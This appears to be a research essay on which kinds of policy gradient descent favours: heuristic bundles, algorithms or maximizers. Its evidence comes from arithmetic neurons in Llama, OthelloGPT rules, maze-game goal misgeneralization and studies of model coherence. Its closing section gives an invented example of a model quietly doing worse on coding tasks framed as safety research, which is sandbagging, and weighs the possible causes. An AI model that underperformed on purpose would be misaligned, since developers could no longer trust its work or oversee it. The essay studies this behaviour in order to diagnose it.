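*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models, including Llama3-8B, on prompts like "226 − 68 =", where the model has to produce the whole answer at once. The models did not use anything like the method children learn at school. A strong preference for short programs should have led them to such a method, because addition has a very short program.

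"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" found the parts of a language model that matter for arithmetic by swapping in activations from other prompts. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic performance. The paper then checked what made each of these neurons fire. One fired for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and others fired for odd numbers or for two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to some rule of this kind. Each rule makes a few answers slightly more probable, and the right answer usually gets the most support.

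When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the prompts where that type of rule applied. The other rules could often make up for the loss.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the rules are tied to one way of writing a problem. In three Llama-3 models, largely the same core neurons handled problems written as symbols, words and Python code. When a model solved a problem as code but failed on it as symbols, copying the activations of at most 50 neurons per layer from the code version to the symbolic one fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. So the heuristics carry over between formats, although only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three.

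*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a wide range of models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and argues that this amounts to a structured procedure and not merely heuristics. This account and the heuristic one can both be right if each group consists of partial rules. But even then the model has a separate group for each digit, where a short program would use one loop for all the digits.

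These findings are strong evidence against program length as a predictor of what SGD finds in a single pass. They probably count against circuit size too, since about 50 gates can add two ten-bit numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues' mechanism uses 3,200 neurons for each operation. That comparison is a little unfair, because Llama reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token and would need extra circuitry to convert tokens into digits and back. Rules about ranges fit the spectral measures well, since their output changes only at the edges of the range, but rules about odd and even numbers don't.

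The bundle's tolerance of damage could also give it a low LLC, by Murfet's argument about error correction, but nobody has measured this.

Networks may also learn heuristics because SGD can add them one at a time, regardless of how complex the final solution is. A single rule about ranges improves the model's predictions as soon as it exists, whereas a procedure for carrying digits is of little use until all its parts work together. Consistent with this, Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules built up gradually in Pythia-6.9B and already accounted for most of its accuracy at the earliest stage where it could do arithmetic well. None of this shows that language models can't follow an algorithm, since models that write out their working can use the school method in the text.

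### Local rules in Othello

OthelloGPT is a transformer with about 25 million weights that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network sees only the list of moves, but it learns to represent the whole board internally, and more than 99% of its predictions are legal.

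The rule for a legal move in Othello is a short loop over eight directions. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked instead for many local rules, fitting a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the board. In the sixth of the eight layers, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule would be "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is mine". Each tree can be written as a list of alternative combinations of such conditions, the form that Mingard used to measure the length of a heuristic bundle.

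Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points when that pattern made it legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group of positions and 0.76% of the second. The rules clearly contribute to the network's predictions, but the average effect is modest and there are 1,135 other neurons, so mechanisms that aren't rules could also contribute a lot. Singh and colleagues mention one, a circuit found in other work that tracks changes of colour across the board from move to move.

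This fits the weight count for plain networks, because OthelloGPT can't run one loop eight times with the same weights. Program length again fits it poorly. But Othello is weak evidence about maximizers, because the network learned from random games with no reward for winning, so a planner would have had no goal to pursue.

### Corners, coins and cheese

Some experiments test which goal an agent has learned, but not how it pursues that goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to change what their CoinRun agents did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games, and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy reward different behaviour. They found that changing an agent's behaviour can take a far larger share than in CoinRun.

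| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

These figures are for ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with their worst-case method, in which an adversary picks levels where the agent has high regret. In the corner game, every version of this method worked at a share of 1%. The strongest version could edit levels and was given the best achievable reward in each one. It worked in all three games at every share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

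Without that knowledge, the adversary has to estimate the best achievable reward from the best result so far. In the game with keys and chests, an agent that collects too many keys rarely gets a high reward by luck in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimates its regret there. With this estimate, training with the adversary that could edit levels worked worse than ordinary training.

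All five measures rank "go to the corner" as simpler than "go to the cheese" (the LLC estimates on the open grid were 126 and 329), so the agents' preference for the corner doesn't help us choose between the measures. The thresholds are harder to explain. According to the formulas for both weight description length and the LLC, even a small share of distinguishing levels should favour the cheese, given enough data. But in the game with the dish, much longer training made the agents only slightly more reliable. Perhaps an agent that already heads for the proxy seldom finds the reward that would correct it, which seems likelier than a huge difference in complexity.

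The change from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese was also gradual. In one maze, tested with the cheese in 122 different places, agents that had trained on more levels that distinguished the two goals reached the cheese in more of those places. A policy with a single stored target should switch all at once. The gradual change looks more like a corner-seeking policy with a growing number of patches, though only examining the inside of the network could confirm this.

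### Do language models become more coherent?

If language models become maximizers as they get larger, their choices should become more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report this trend in *Utility Engineering*. They asked many models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes. Larger models less often had cyclic preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and a single utility scale predicted their choices better.

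This utility function rules out most patterns of choice, unlike the trivial kind that fits any behaviour. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so there are 2^45 possible patterns of choice, and only about one in 10 million of them fits a consistent ranking. A ranking is also much shorter to describe than 45 unrelated choices, so the trend fits program length as a measure of complexity. But a model could give consistent answers because it has learned which outcomes people tend to prefer, without searching for ways to bring any of them about.

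In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models repeat tasks many times and split their errors into a part that was the same every time and a part that varied. They call a model incoherent to the extent that its errors vary. Errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but often not on hard ones.

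They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. A model that produces text step by step is a dynamical system, in which each state determines what can come next. Very few dynamical systems move steadily towards a fixed objective, so it is hard to train a model that does.

This argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments about schemers. The rarity of optimizers among all dynamical systems would matter only if SGD were about equally likely to produce any of those systems, and it isn't. We need to know what share of the weight settings that earn high reward implement optimizers.

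Incoherent failures are also weak evidence against a planner. Suppose C makes a random move 1% of the time in a game where one mistake is fatal. It fails in 63% of 100-move games, in a different way each time, although it always searches for the same target. A, which always goes to the corner, fails the same way every time. So the measure separates reliable policies from unreliable ones better than it separates maximizers from heuristics. The two studies don't conflict, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make inconsistent errors in a long task.

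### Instruction-followers that hold back

Instruction-following can also depend on context. In an invented example, a model quietly does worse work on coding tasks when developers describe them as safety research than when they describe matching tasks as research on making models more capable. Some of the safety tasks are also ethically questionable, such as training another model to deceive its users.

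Several of our policy types could produce this gap. A heuristic bundle might contain a rule that lowers effort when a request looks harmful. An instruction-follower might have a second standard, learned from its safety training, that sometimes outweighs the instruction. A maximizer with a goal of its own might hold back when the work threatens that goal. All three need more bits than "do what the instruction says" alone, so program length and weight description length count against such a gap unless training rewarded it or it followed from something else the model learned. An exception that applies to few inputs barely raises average sensitivity.

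Developers could narrow down the cause by varying the tasks' framing and ethics separately. If harmless tasks with a safety label produced the same drop, a rule triggered by the label would be the likelier explanation. If only ethically questionable tasks produced it, regardless of their label, the model's ethical standards would be the likelier explanation.
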